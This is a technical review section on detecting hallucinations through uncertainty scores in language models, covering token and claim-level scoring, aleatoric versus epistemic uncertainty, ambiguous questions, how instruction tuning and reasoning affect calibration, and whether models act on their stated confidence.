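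### Finding the false words in a biography

Yeh and colleagues tested how well token scores locate hallucinations inside 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, which they call entities and which include ordinary words as well as names and dates. For example, in a sentence that describes Lanny Flaherty as an American actor born on 18 December 1949, "American" is supported and the date is a hallucination. The biographies came from an earlier dataset, where they had been split into single facts and checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o used those results to label the entities, and the researchers corrected the labels by hand. About 15% of the entities were hallucinated.

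Seventeen open-weight models then computed token probabilities for the same biographies. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, the scores measure how likely its words were under another model. An earlier version of the study, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, gives these results for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows what the precision and recall would mean for an average biography, which has 120 entities, 18 of them hallucinated.

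| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | About 90 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 120 |
| TokenSAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 35 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 31 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the first three scores flag too many entities, but this is partly because of how they chose the thresholds. For each score they used the threshold with the highest F1, and flagging every entity already gives an F1 of 0.26. If a score hardly separates hallucinated entities from the rest, the highest F1 comes from flagging nearly everything, as happened with claim-conditioned probability. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms, but with an AUROC of 0.57 it would also miss most hallucinations.

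TokenSAR and Focus do better because they use context. TokenSAR weights each word by its effect on the meaning, but it misses many false names. Deleting one word of a name like "Santa Cruz" barely changes the sentence's meaning, so each word gets a low weight.

Focus combines several adjustments. It ignores words that are not keywords, such as "is" and "to", and reduces the influence of how common a word is in general. It also carries doubt forward from earlier words, in proportion to the attention that the current word pays to them. The score of token *i* is

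$$y_i = \mathbb{1}[x_i \in \mathcal{K}]\,\Bigl(h_i + 0.9 \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\, y_j\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of keywords, $h_i$ combines the token's adjusted negative log-probability and entropy, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention from token *i* to the earlier token *j*.

Carrying doubt forward helps because errors and uncertainty occur in different parts of a sentence. The models hallucinated 9% of the first six words and 36% of the last six, but they were least certain at the beginning. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, negative log-probability was high for "Fernandinho began" and low for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", because the club's name was easy to predict once the text had mentioned a Ukrainian club. Focus carried the doubt from the earlier phrase forward to the name. This can also raise the score of a correct word that follows a doubtful one.

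The keyword filter, which doesn't measure uncertainty, may account for much of the gain. In a hypothetical split, a filter drops half of the 120 entities but only 3 of the 18 hallucinations. Even ranking the rest at random would then give an AUROC of 0.70. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus still gives high scores to many correct names, such as "A Bronx Tale" in the list of films. Focus therefore seems better at separating names from function words than at separating true names from false ones.

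The choice of score mattered much more than the model that computed the probabilities. Larger versions of the same model usually improved results by less than 0.01. All the scores performed poorly, with an F1 of around 0.2, when fewer than 10% of the entities in a biography were hallucinated. F1 tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the scores rank entities just as well, but most of the flagged entities in such a biography would still be false alarms.

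### Scoring each claim

Splitting an answer into claims makes the task more like answering short factual questions. Each claim is either supported or not, and it can be compared with other samples separately from the rest of the answer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways of doing this without access to token probabilities. In the simplest, a language model extracts the claims from the original answer, and an NLI model compares each claim *s* with *m* other complete answers $y_j$ to the same prompt:

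$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s)$$

The function η can be the probability that the answer entails the claim, or one minus the probability that the answer contradicts the claim. These two choices treat omissions very differently, as an example with five other biographies shows. The example assumes that the NLI model gives only probabilities of 0 or 1.

| Claim | The other five biographies | Confidence by entailment | Confidence by non-contradiction |
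|---|---|---|---|
| Profession, true | All agree | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First school, true | One agrees, four omit it | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Date of birth, false | All give other dates | 0 | 0 |
| Award, false | All omit it | 0 | 1.0 |
| Birthplace, false | All repeat the error | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both versions detect the false date, which the average over the whole biography had missed. Entailment also detects the invented award, but it gives low confidence to the true school because few of the sampled biographies mention it. A true detail that rarely appears in the samples can therefore look like a hallucination. Neither version detects the wrong birthplace, because splitting an answer into claims doesn't help when every sample contains the same error.

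Other methods in the comparison use more steps. One also splits the sampled answers into claims and compares each claim with the most similar claim in each sample. Another builds a graph linking each distinct claim to the answers that contain it, then measures how central each claim is. The long-answer version of semantic entropy by Farquhar and colleagues turns each claim into a question, such as "When was she born?", and asks the model for several short answers, because uncertainty scores work best on short answers.

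Bouchard and colleagues found that simple entailment performed as well as or better than the more complex claim-level methods. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. A sentence often contains both true and false claims, as in the Flaherty example, and a single score can't separate them, just as a single score for a whole biography can't.

The methods also differ greatly in cost. For an answer with 20 claims and five samples, they need roughly the following:

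| Method | Text to generate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Claim with whole answers | 5 long answers, 1 list of claims | 100 |
| Claim with most similar claims | 5 long answers, 6 lists of claims | 2,000 |
| Claim as a question | 1 list of claims, 20 questions, 120 short answers | 100 |

The second row assumes that each sample also contains 20 claims, and the third assumes that the model answers each question six times. Even the least demanding method requires the model to write the answer five more times. *IUQ* (2026), another claim-level method, also samples five long answers for each item.

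Claim scores can help correct an answer as well as flag errors. A system can remove low-confidence claims and rewrite the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues found this very effective at making long answers more factual. In the example, removing every claim with an entailment confidence below 0.5 would delete the false date and the award, but it would also delete the true school and leave the false birthplace. The share of supported claims would therefore rise only from two-fifths to a half.

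How well claim scores work also depends on how the answer is split into claims. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) added a second round of splitting because the first often left more than one claim in a sentence. It also describes ways to score these claims using methods for short answers. In one, a model writes a question that the claim answers, and the claim is scored as the answer to that question. In another, the model answers the question again, and the claim gets a high uncertainty score if the new answer doesn't match it.

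Splitting long answers into claims only partly restores the link between uncertainty and hallucination. *MUCH* (2025), a test set with 20,700 labelled claims in English, French, Spanish and German, found that strong existing methods still had substantial room for improvement in accuracy and efficiency. It recommends judging methods at low false-alarm rates, because an answer with many claims gives a detector many chances to flag a correct one. It also splits answers with a fast program instead of a language model, so that claims can be checked as the answer is being written.

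Trained probes avoid repeated sampling. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes probes that learn from labelled entities in long answers and also detect wrong answers in mathematical reasoning. The labels are expensive, but labelled answers from one model can train effective probes for others.

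## When is a model uncertain but right?

Uncertainty scores can also be high for supported answers, which is a false alarm. Suppose someone asks a model ten times to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, and it answers "Elsa" five times and "Anna" five times. All ten answers are right, but their semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, which is higher than the 0 nats it would be if the model wrongly named Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times.

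| Ten samples | Wrong answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Elsa", 5 "Anna" | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 "Canberra", 5 "Sydney" | 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 "Canberra" | 0 | 0 |
| 10 "Sydney" | 10 | 0 |

In a test with only the *Frozen* answers and the ten "Sydney" answers, the AUROC would be 0, because every right answer would have a higher score than every wrong one.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

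The *Frozen* answers vary because the film has two princesses, so the question has two right answers. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training would not remove it. The split between Canberra and Sydney is epistemic because it comes from incomplete knowledge, and more training could teach the model Australia's capital. Only this second kind of uncertainty gives a reason to expect a hallucination.

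In principle, the entropy decomposition introduced earlier separates the two by comparing versions of a model with different parameters. The expected entropy of a single version is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. With two versions, the decomposition gives these values:

| Answers of the two versions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both split evenly between "Elsa" and "Anna" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
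| One always "Canberra", the other always "Sydney" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One always "Elsa", the other always "Anna" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both always "Sydney" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition works as intended for the even split and for the disagreement about Australia. But when one version always names one princess and the other always names another, the decomposition classifies all the uncertainty as missing knowledge, although neither version is ever wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that mutual information can be high even when the average prediction is exactly right.

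The decomposition is also hard to compute for language models because it requires a probability distribution over parameters. Liang and colleagues note that large language models have too many parameters for the usual approximations, and that outsiders often can't access the parameters. Tomov and colleagues replace the distribution with three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These models also differ in design and training data, so their disagreement doesn't measure the uncertainty of any one of them.

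*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from a single model, using how sensitive its output is to changes in its parameters. On TruthfulQA, the epistemic estimate predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.55, the aleatoric estimate with 0.60 and the two combined with 0.63. The epistemic estimate should have predicted wrong answers better than the aleatoric one, but a gap this small may be noise.

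The kind of uncertainty also depends on the prompt. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" has several right answers until the user names a country. After that, any remaining uncertainty about the answer is epistemic.

### Where false alarms come from

Harmless differences in wording can make a model seem uncertain when its answer is right. This cause of false alarms is the easiest to remove, because semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. The false alarms that remain occur mainly where the grouping fails, as it did with "1998" and "1 October 1998".

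Half-remembered facts are a harder problem. In the sotorasib example, the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.6, and semantic entropy is 0.90 even when the displayed answer is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence, a system that flags all of them catches 40 errors and raises 60 false alarms. Because this uncertainty is epistemic, even a perfect method for removing ambiguity would not prevent these false alarms.

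A question with several right answers raises a model's uncertainty score even if the model knows them all. If the model divides its probability evenly among *N* right answers, each has a negative log-probability of log *N*, which is 1.39 for four answers and 2.30 for ten.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. A question of the second kind asks for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 rewrote the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

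Averaged over five models, all 16 uncertainty scores did worse on questions with several right answers. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR), computed over the first 75% of rejections, fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for semantic entropy and from 0.61 to 0.26 for stated confidence.

The PRR of semantic entropy fell much more for some models than for others. It fell only from 0.58 to 0.55 on average for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but the published figures imply a fall from about 0.60 to 0.25 for the two stronger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Stronger models may be able to produce more of the valid answers, so that more of their variation is among correct answers. However, GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on the others, too few for a precise PRR.

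Underspecified questions had the opposite effect. The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases and otherwise picked one interpretation. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than for wrong answers to clear ones. An underspecified question causes a false alarm only if the sampled answers follow different interpretations. This may be why *MAQA* (2024), a test of questions with several answers, found a much larger fall in AUROC on its own questions than on the ambiguous ones in the older AmbigQA set.

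### Comparing scores with a true distribution of answers

When a question has several right answers, marking a model's response right or wrong can't show whether the model gives each answer a suitable probability. Tomov and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each answer should be. They searched Wikipedia for passages containing a candidate answer and keywords from the question, and used an entailment model to check that each passage states the fact. For the *Frozen* question, they counted 188 such passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets are MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

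They define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between this true distribution $p^*$ and the model's distribution *p*:

$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The measure is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the larger distance gets the higher uncertainty score. As with AUROC, random scores would give 0.5. The table averages results over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except that mutual information compares three models at a time.

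| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information between models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden states (small neural network) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

All of these scores fall close to chance on MAQA\*. The contrast with TriviaQA grows with model size. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), semantic entropy's performance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often know none of the correct answers, so the variation in their answers does reflect missing knowledge.

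A theoretical result explains why entropy works on TriviaQA. It assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, so the distance is just the negative log-probability of that answer. If entropy is high, no answer can have a probability close to 1, including the right one, so the distance must be large. The guarantee for low entropy is weaker:

$$P\bigl(p(\text{right}) \ge \gamma \mid H \le \delta\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,P(H \le \delta)}$$

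Here δ is the entropy threshold, γ is the lowest probability that the top answer can have below this threshold, and $\bar L$ is the average negative log-probability of the right answer over all questions. If δ is 0.325, then γ is 0.9. Suppose that 80% of questions fall below the threshold and $\bar L$ is 0.2. The right answer then has a probability of at least 0.9 in at least 89% of those questions. If $\bar L$ is 2, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore guarantees few confident errors only when $\bar L$ is low, which already means that the model makes few of them.

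Even these guarantees disappear when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that any distribution a model produces exactly matches one possible true distribution and is far from another. For example, an even split between two answers is right if both are valid but wrong if only one is, and no score computed from the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish these cases.

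The low values in these experiments are weaker evidence about hallucination than they seem, because the experiments measure distance from the Wikipedia distribution rather than error. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its distance is 0.89 because it never answers "Anna". (Tomov and colleagues give answers missing from the samples a probability of 0.01.) A model that answers "Elsa" and "Anna" a quarter of the time each, and one false name the other half, has a distance of only 0.75. Semantic entropy is 0 for the first model and 1.04 for the second, which is the right order for detecting hallucinations, but this test counts it as a mistake because the first model's distance is larger.

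The counts are also open to question. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses the two data sets and defends the counts as a measure of ambiguity that doesn't depend on any model. This defense supports using the counts to show that a question has several answers, but not to conclude that a good model should name Elsa twice as often as Anna. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach these proportions with unlimited data.

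### Repeated prompting

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried to isolate epistemic uncertainty in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). According to Tomov and colleagues, their method rests on the idea that a model that knows an answer is less likely to change it when the prompt contains a wrong one. The program asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. It then measures how strongly the answers depend on one another. For two rounds, the score is

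$$I(y_1;y_2) = \sum_{y_1,y_2} p(y_1,y_2)\log\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

If the model picks "Elsa" or "Anna" at random each time, regardless of what the prompt contains, the score is 0, so there is no false alarm. If the model doesn't know Australia's capital and copies whichever city is already in the prompt, the score is 0.69.

The method fails when models behave in other ways. If the prompt contains "Elsa", a model may name the other princess to avoid repetition, which also gives a score of 0.69. A model that can answer a question correctly may still adopt a false answer from the prompt, as models did with the misleading passages described above. Tomov and colleagues consider the method's assumptions unrealistic for this reason. If the model answers "Sydney" in every round, the score is 0.

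In their tests, repeated prompting scored 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA\* and 0.61 on AmbigQA\*, about the same as semantic entropy. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested how well both methods predict wrong answers from Qwen3-14B. Repeated prompting had a PRR of 0.20 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on AmbigQA, much lower than semantic entropy's 0.64 and 0.42. The studies used different models and measures, but neither found that repeated prompting had an advantage over semantic entropy on ambiguous questions.

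### Detecting ambiguity separately

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead estimate ambiguity separately and use it to interpret the uncertainty score. They train one small network to predict errors on clear questions and another to predict errors on ambiguous ones. A classifier estimates the probability $\hat a$ that a question is ambiguous, and the system mixes the two predictions accordingly:

$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_{\text{clear}}(x) + \hat a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}(x)$$

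where *x* is one or more uncertainty scores. The table gives PRR for Qwen3-14B. "Labels" means that the system used the data set's own ambiguity labels, which people wrote for AmbigQA and a language model wrote for TriviaQA.

| Score | AmbigQA: score only | AmbigQA: classifier | AmbigQA: labels | TriviaQA: score only | TriviaQA: classifier | TriviaQA: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
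| Sequence probability | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| All six scores tested | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The gains are large for semantic entropy but small once the system uses all six scores, and ambiguity may not be the main reason for them. On TriviaQA, the classifier raises repeated prompting from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels don't improve it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may help because it draws on features that predict errors directly, such as the number of different answers among the samples. For these two data sets, Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose settings using the same questions they report results on, which can inflate the results.

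One example shows both the benefit and the fragility of adjusting for ambiguity. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, and a version that adjusts for ambiguity lowered this to 0%. Yet the ambiguity classifier gave the question only a 53% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

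Ambiguity can also be detected without generating any answers. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to list possible clarifications of a question, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. The interpretations can be weighted by plausibility. If the ten-dollar bill is American with probability 0.8, Canadian with 0.1 and Australian with 0.1, the entropy is 0.64, compared with 1.10 for equal weights.

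One paper argues that a model's answers can hide a question's ambiguity or exaggerate it. If the model makes the same guess under every interpretation, an ambiguous question can seem clear. If its answers change with small changes in wording, a clear question can seem ambiguous. In tests on text questions, questions about images and database queries, the paper's weighted method identified ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that generates answers. The methods that generate answers needed 4 to 26 times as many output tokens. On AmbigQA, the best versions of the two approaches performed almost equally well.

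The method can flag ambiguity that makes no difference to the answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether measured by total height or by highest occupied floor, but the method still counts two interpretations. Nahum and colleagues reply that the difference can matter later in a conversation.

They also used the scores to decide when to ask the user for clarification on AmbigQA. One version of their method had modestly higher final accuracy than the other uncertainty-based policies they compared. With an AUROC of 0.63, such a system would often ask about clear questions and fail to ask about ambiguous ones. After the user clarifies a question, the system still needs a different score to judge whether the model can answer it correctly.

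## How does training change the link?

An uncertainty score can only measure the uncertainty that remains in a model's outputs after training. Pretraining produces a base model, whose probabilities often match its accuracy. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example answers and people's judgments of its own answers, and many newer models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer. These later stages mostly reward good answers rather than accurate probabilities, which can remove the variation between answers that many uncertainty scores rely on.

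### Why base models are calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that pretraining often gives a model sensible confidence in the meaning of a whole answer. There is no obvious reason why it should, since pretraining adjusts the model's predictions one token at a time. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. If a model is calibrated in this sense, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

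Their explanation starts from a model that fails this test. Suppose it is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. The model could then predict the correct answers better by moving some probability away from its favourite. If *z* is a complete answer, $C^*$ the largest group and $\pi^*$ the probability of that group, the adjustment is

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(\pi^*)\,\mathbb{1}[z \in C^*]}$$

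where τ is a number that depends only on the confidence, and the indicator is 1 for answers in the largest group and 0 for all others. In the example, τ = −0.44 lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. The average negative log-probability, counting only the choice between the largest group and everything else, falls from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this form would improve its predictions.

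The rest of the argument is less secure because it relies on two assumptions, and the researchers prove only weaker versions of both. The first is that pretraining makes every easy improvement to the model. The second is that this adjustment is easy if the model can predict from the question alone which meanings its answer is likely to have. The model needs this prediction before it writes the first word because the adjustment shifts probability from the first token onwards.

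The experiments fit the theory well. In more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Calibration varied little with model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On maths problems, the models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, presumably because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Base models were underconfident in these tests. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

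For base models and short answers, disagreement between samples reflects the risk of error. But a calibrated model can still make most of its errors with high confidence, as in the earlier example with 980 confident answers.

### What instruction tuning does to probabilities

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and these match their chances of being right. If training gives one point for a right answer, the model averages 0.52 points by sampling in these proportions and 0.60 by always giving the first answer. A model that learns to maximise this reward will therefore always give the first answer, and its semantic entropy will fall from 0.67 to zero even though it has learned nothing new about the question.

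Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of training harms calibration. The first was the base model. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer over alternatives. Only the third version was badly calibrated. Instruct models in their tests were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

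OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early example of this effect. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the answer letters were well calibrated, but the tuned model's were much worse calibrated. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with up to 20 open-weight models of roughly 8 to 120 billion parameters.

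Most of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single letter, although some Mistral models were exceptions. Calibration also worsened, to varying degrees across models. Calibration errors were larger on graduate-level science and maths questions than on MMLU, which mainly tests factual knowledge. If the chosen letter has a probability close to 1 whether it is right or wrong, token entropy and negative log-probability are of little use for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

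Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, where they write that tuning improves uncertainty estimates. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Each reply contained a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token score averages log-probabilities over the whole reply, including the explanation. The table shows two sizes of Qwen3 in three versions: base, tuned, and tuned with reasoning switched on.

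| Qwen3 version | Accuracy | Token ECE | Token AUROC | Stated number, ECE | Stated number, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 4B tuned | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 4B reasoning | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 30B base | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 30B tuned | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 30B reasoning | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

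Tuning made the token score's calibration worse in both sizes, and in all six pairs of base and tuned models that Tao and colleagues tested. This agrees with the other studies but not with their own summary. However, tuning also raised the token score's AUROC in five of the six pairs, meaning the score was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For detecting hallucinations, ranking matters more than calibration, since a developer with labelled answers can rescale the scores to correct the calibration.

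### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning appears to improve every measure in the table, but part of the improvement comes from the models being right more often. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Qwen3-4B's average stated confidence was at most 0.90 after tuning and 0.93 with reasoning. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was close to these limits and hardly changed, while its accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77.

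The rise in AUROC is better evidence that reasoning helps detect errors, though the figures may overstate how well reasoning models do. Tao and colleagues left out replies without a readable answer or confidence, on average 17% of the total. Reasoning models often failed to give one because they ran out of space, which probably happens more on hard questions, so the excluded replies were probably harder than average.

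Müller and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning depends on the developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral still put nearly all their probability on one letter. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models spread it more widely and were better calibrated. In their reasoning, gpt-oss and Magistral seemed to commit to one option, while the others seemed to weigh several. Müller and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in training, which the developers have not disclosed.

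This comparison uses only one or two models per developer. Magistral often reasoned without finishing, so the researchers cut its reasoning short and added a sentence telling it to answer. The probability of an answer letter is also hard to interpret after a long chain of reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a probability close to 1, even if the earlier steps were doubtful.

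### Confidence in numbers and in words

Developers can avoid token probabilities by asking the model how sure it is. Tao and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One used the number in the reply, and the other had a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the wording sounded. The table gives AUROC for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated number | Wording |
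|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Averaged over all 80 models, the wording did best, and Tao and colleagues recommend it. Much of its advantage seems to come from small models such as Qwen3-0.6B, which often failed to follow the instructions. The second model rated the resulting replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so for these models the score partly measures whether a reply is well formed. For the stronger models in the table, a plain number works about as well.

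Which score looks best also depends on the measure. For GPT-4.1, token probabilities have a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the model's stated confidence, but stated confidence ranks answers better. All three scores ranked answers better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. This is discouraging for catching invented facts, because the second group depends more on recall.

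In the science benchmark by Müller and colleagues, stated confidence did much worse. They collected 685,000 long answers from 12 tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice and calculation questions. The models mostly gave the same few high confidence values, and for the instruction-tuned models these were not meaningfully related to correctness. Only some reasoning models did better, especially gpt-oss on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models and did not track correctness either.

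The share of ten samples that agreed with an answer was the only well-calibrated score. The fourth score, claim-conditioned probability, was poorly calibrated because it multiplies one value per token, so a thousand tokens with a value of 0.99 each give a confidence of 0.00004. This makes the scores too small but doesn't necessarily change how they rank answers. Agnimo and colleagues, who measured ranking with AUROC, had found the same score to be the steadiest across their four tasks.

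Differences in measurement probably explain part of the conflict over stated confidence too. Müller and colleagues relied mainly on calibration plots, whose wide bins hide small differences in confidence that can still rank answers well. Their task was also different, because the model judged each option of a multiple-choice question separately as correct or incorrect. Rejecting every option would have been right three times out of four. This difference in task also makes it uncertain how well their result for agreement carries over to open questions.

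Tao and colleagues still provide good support for using agreement between samples. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-32B, agreement had a calibration error of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, while token probabilities, stated numbers and wording had errors between 0.15 and 0.23 and AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.71. For the 8B model, however, agreement ranked answers no better than wording did.

### The same model on two exams

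The choice of questions can matter even more than the choice of measure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to state a numerical confidence on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has much harder questions from many fields.

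| Model | HLE: average confidence | HLE: ECE | GPQA: average confidence | GPQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

Gemini 3 Flash appears well calibrated on GPQA but badly overconfident on HLE, because its accuracy is much lower on HLE while its confidence hardly changes. GPT-4.1-mini is the most extreme case. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was about 66% on GPQA and 7% on HLE, while its stated confidence differed by only one percentage point. Good calibration on a benchmark may therefore mean only that the model's usual confidence happens to match its accuracy there.

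Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed Gemini 3 Flash's HLE answers in order of stated confidence, lowest first, the remaining answers' accuracy averaged 0.52. Random removal would have left it at about 0.38.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models use their stated confidence to decide when to decline to answer. The prompt used the grading scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, but stated the penalty for a wrong answer, λ points, instead of the confidence threshold. The threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so with a penalty of 10 points a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100 points, only if it is at least 99% sure.

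The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties. Their confidence didn't change with the penalty, and explicitly instructing them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score on HLE, divided by 1 + λ, was −0.54. If a program had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score would have been −0.09.

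Wang and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to use it. This is only partly convincing, because under the threshold rule all ten models still scored below zero on HLE at these penalties and would have scored higher by declining every question. The gain was smaller on GPQA, where the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score, averaged over all penalties, from 0.25 to 0.32.

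Kumaran (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In four models without reasoning and four with it, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, changing the model's internal activity along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained, so the connection is not just a correlation.

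Both findings can be true. Suppose a model abandons only the 2% of answers in which it has the least confidence, whatever the penalty for errors. Its confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it will abandon, but the penalty has no effect on that choice. The studies also asked for the decision at different times. Wang and colleagues asked for an answer or a refusal in a single reply, while Kumaran let models abstain after they had answered.

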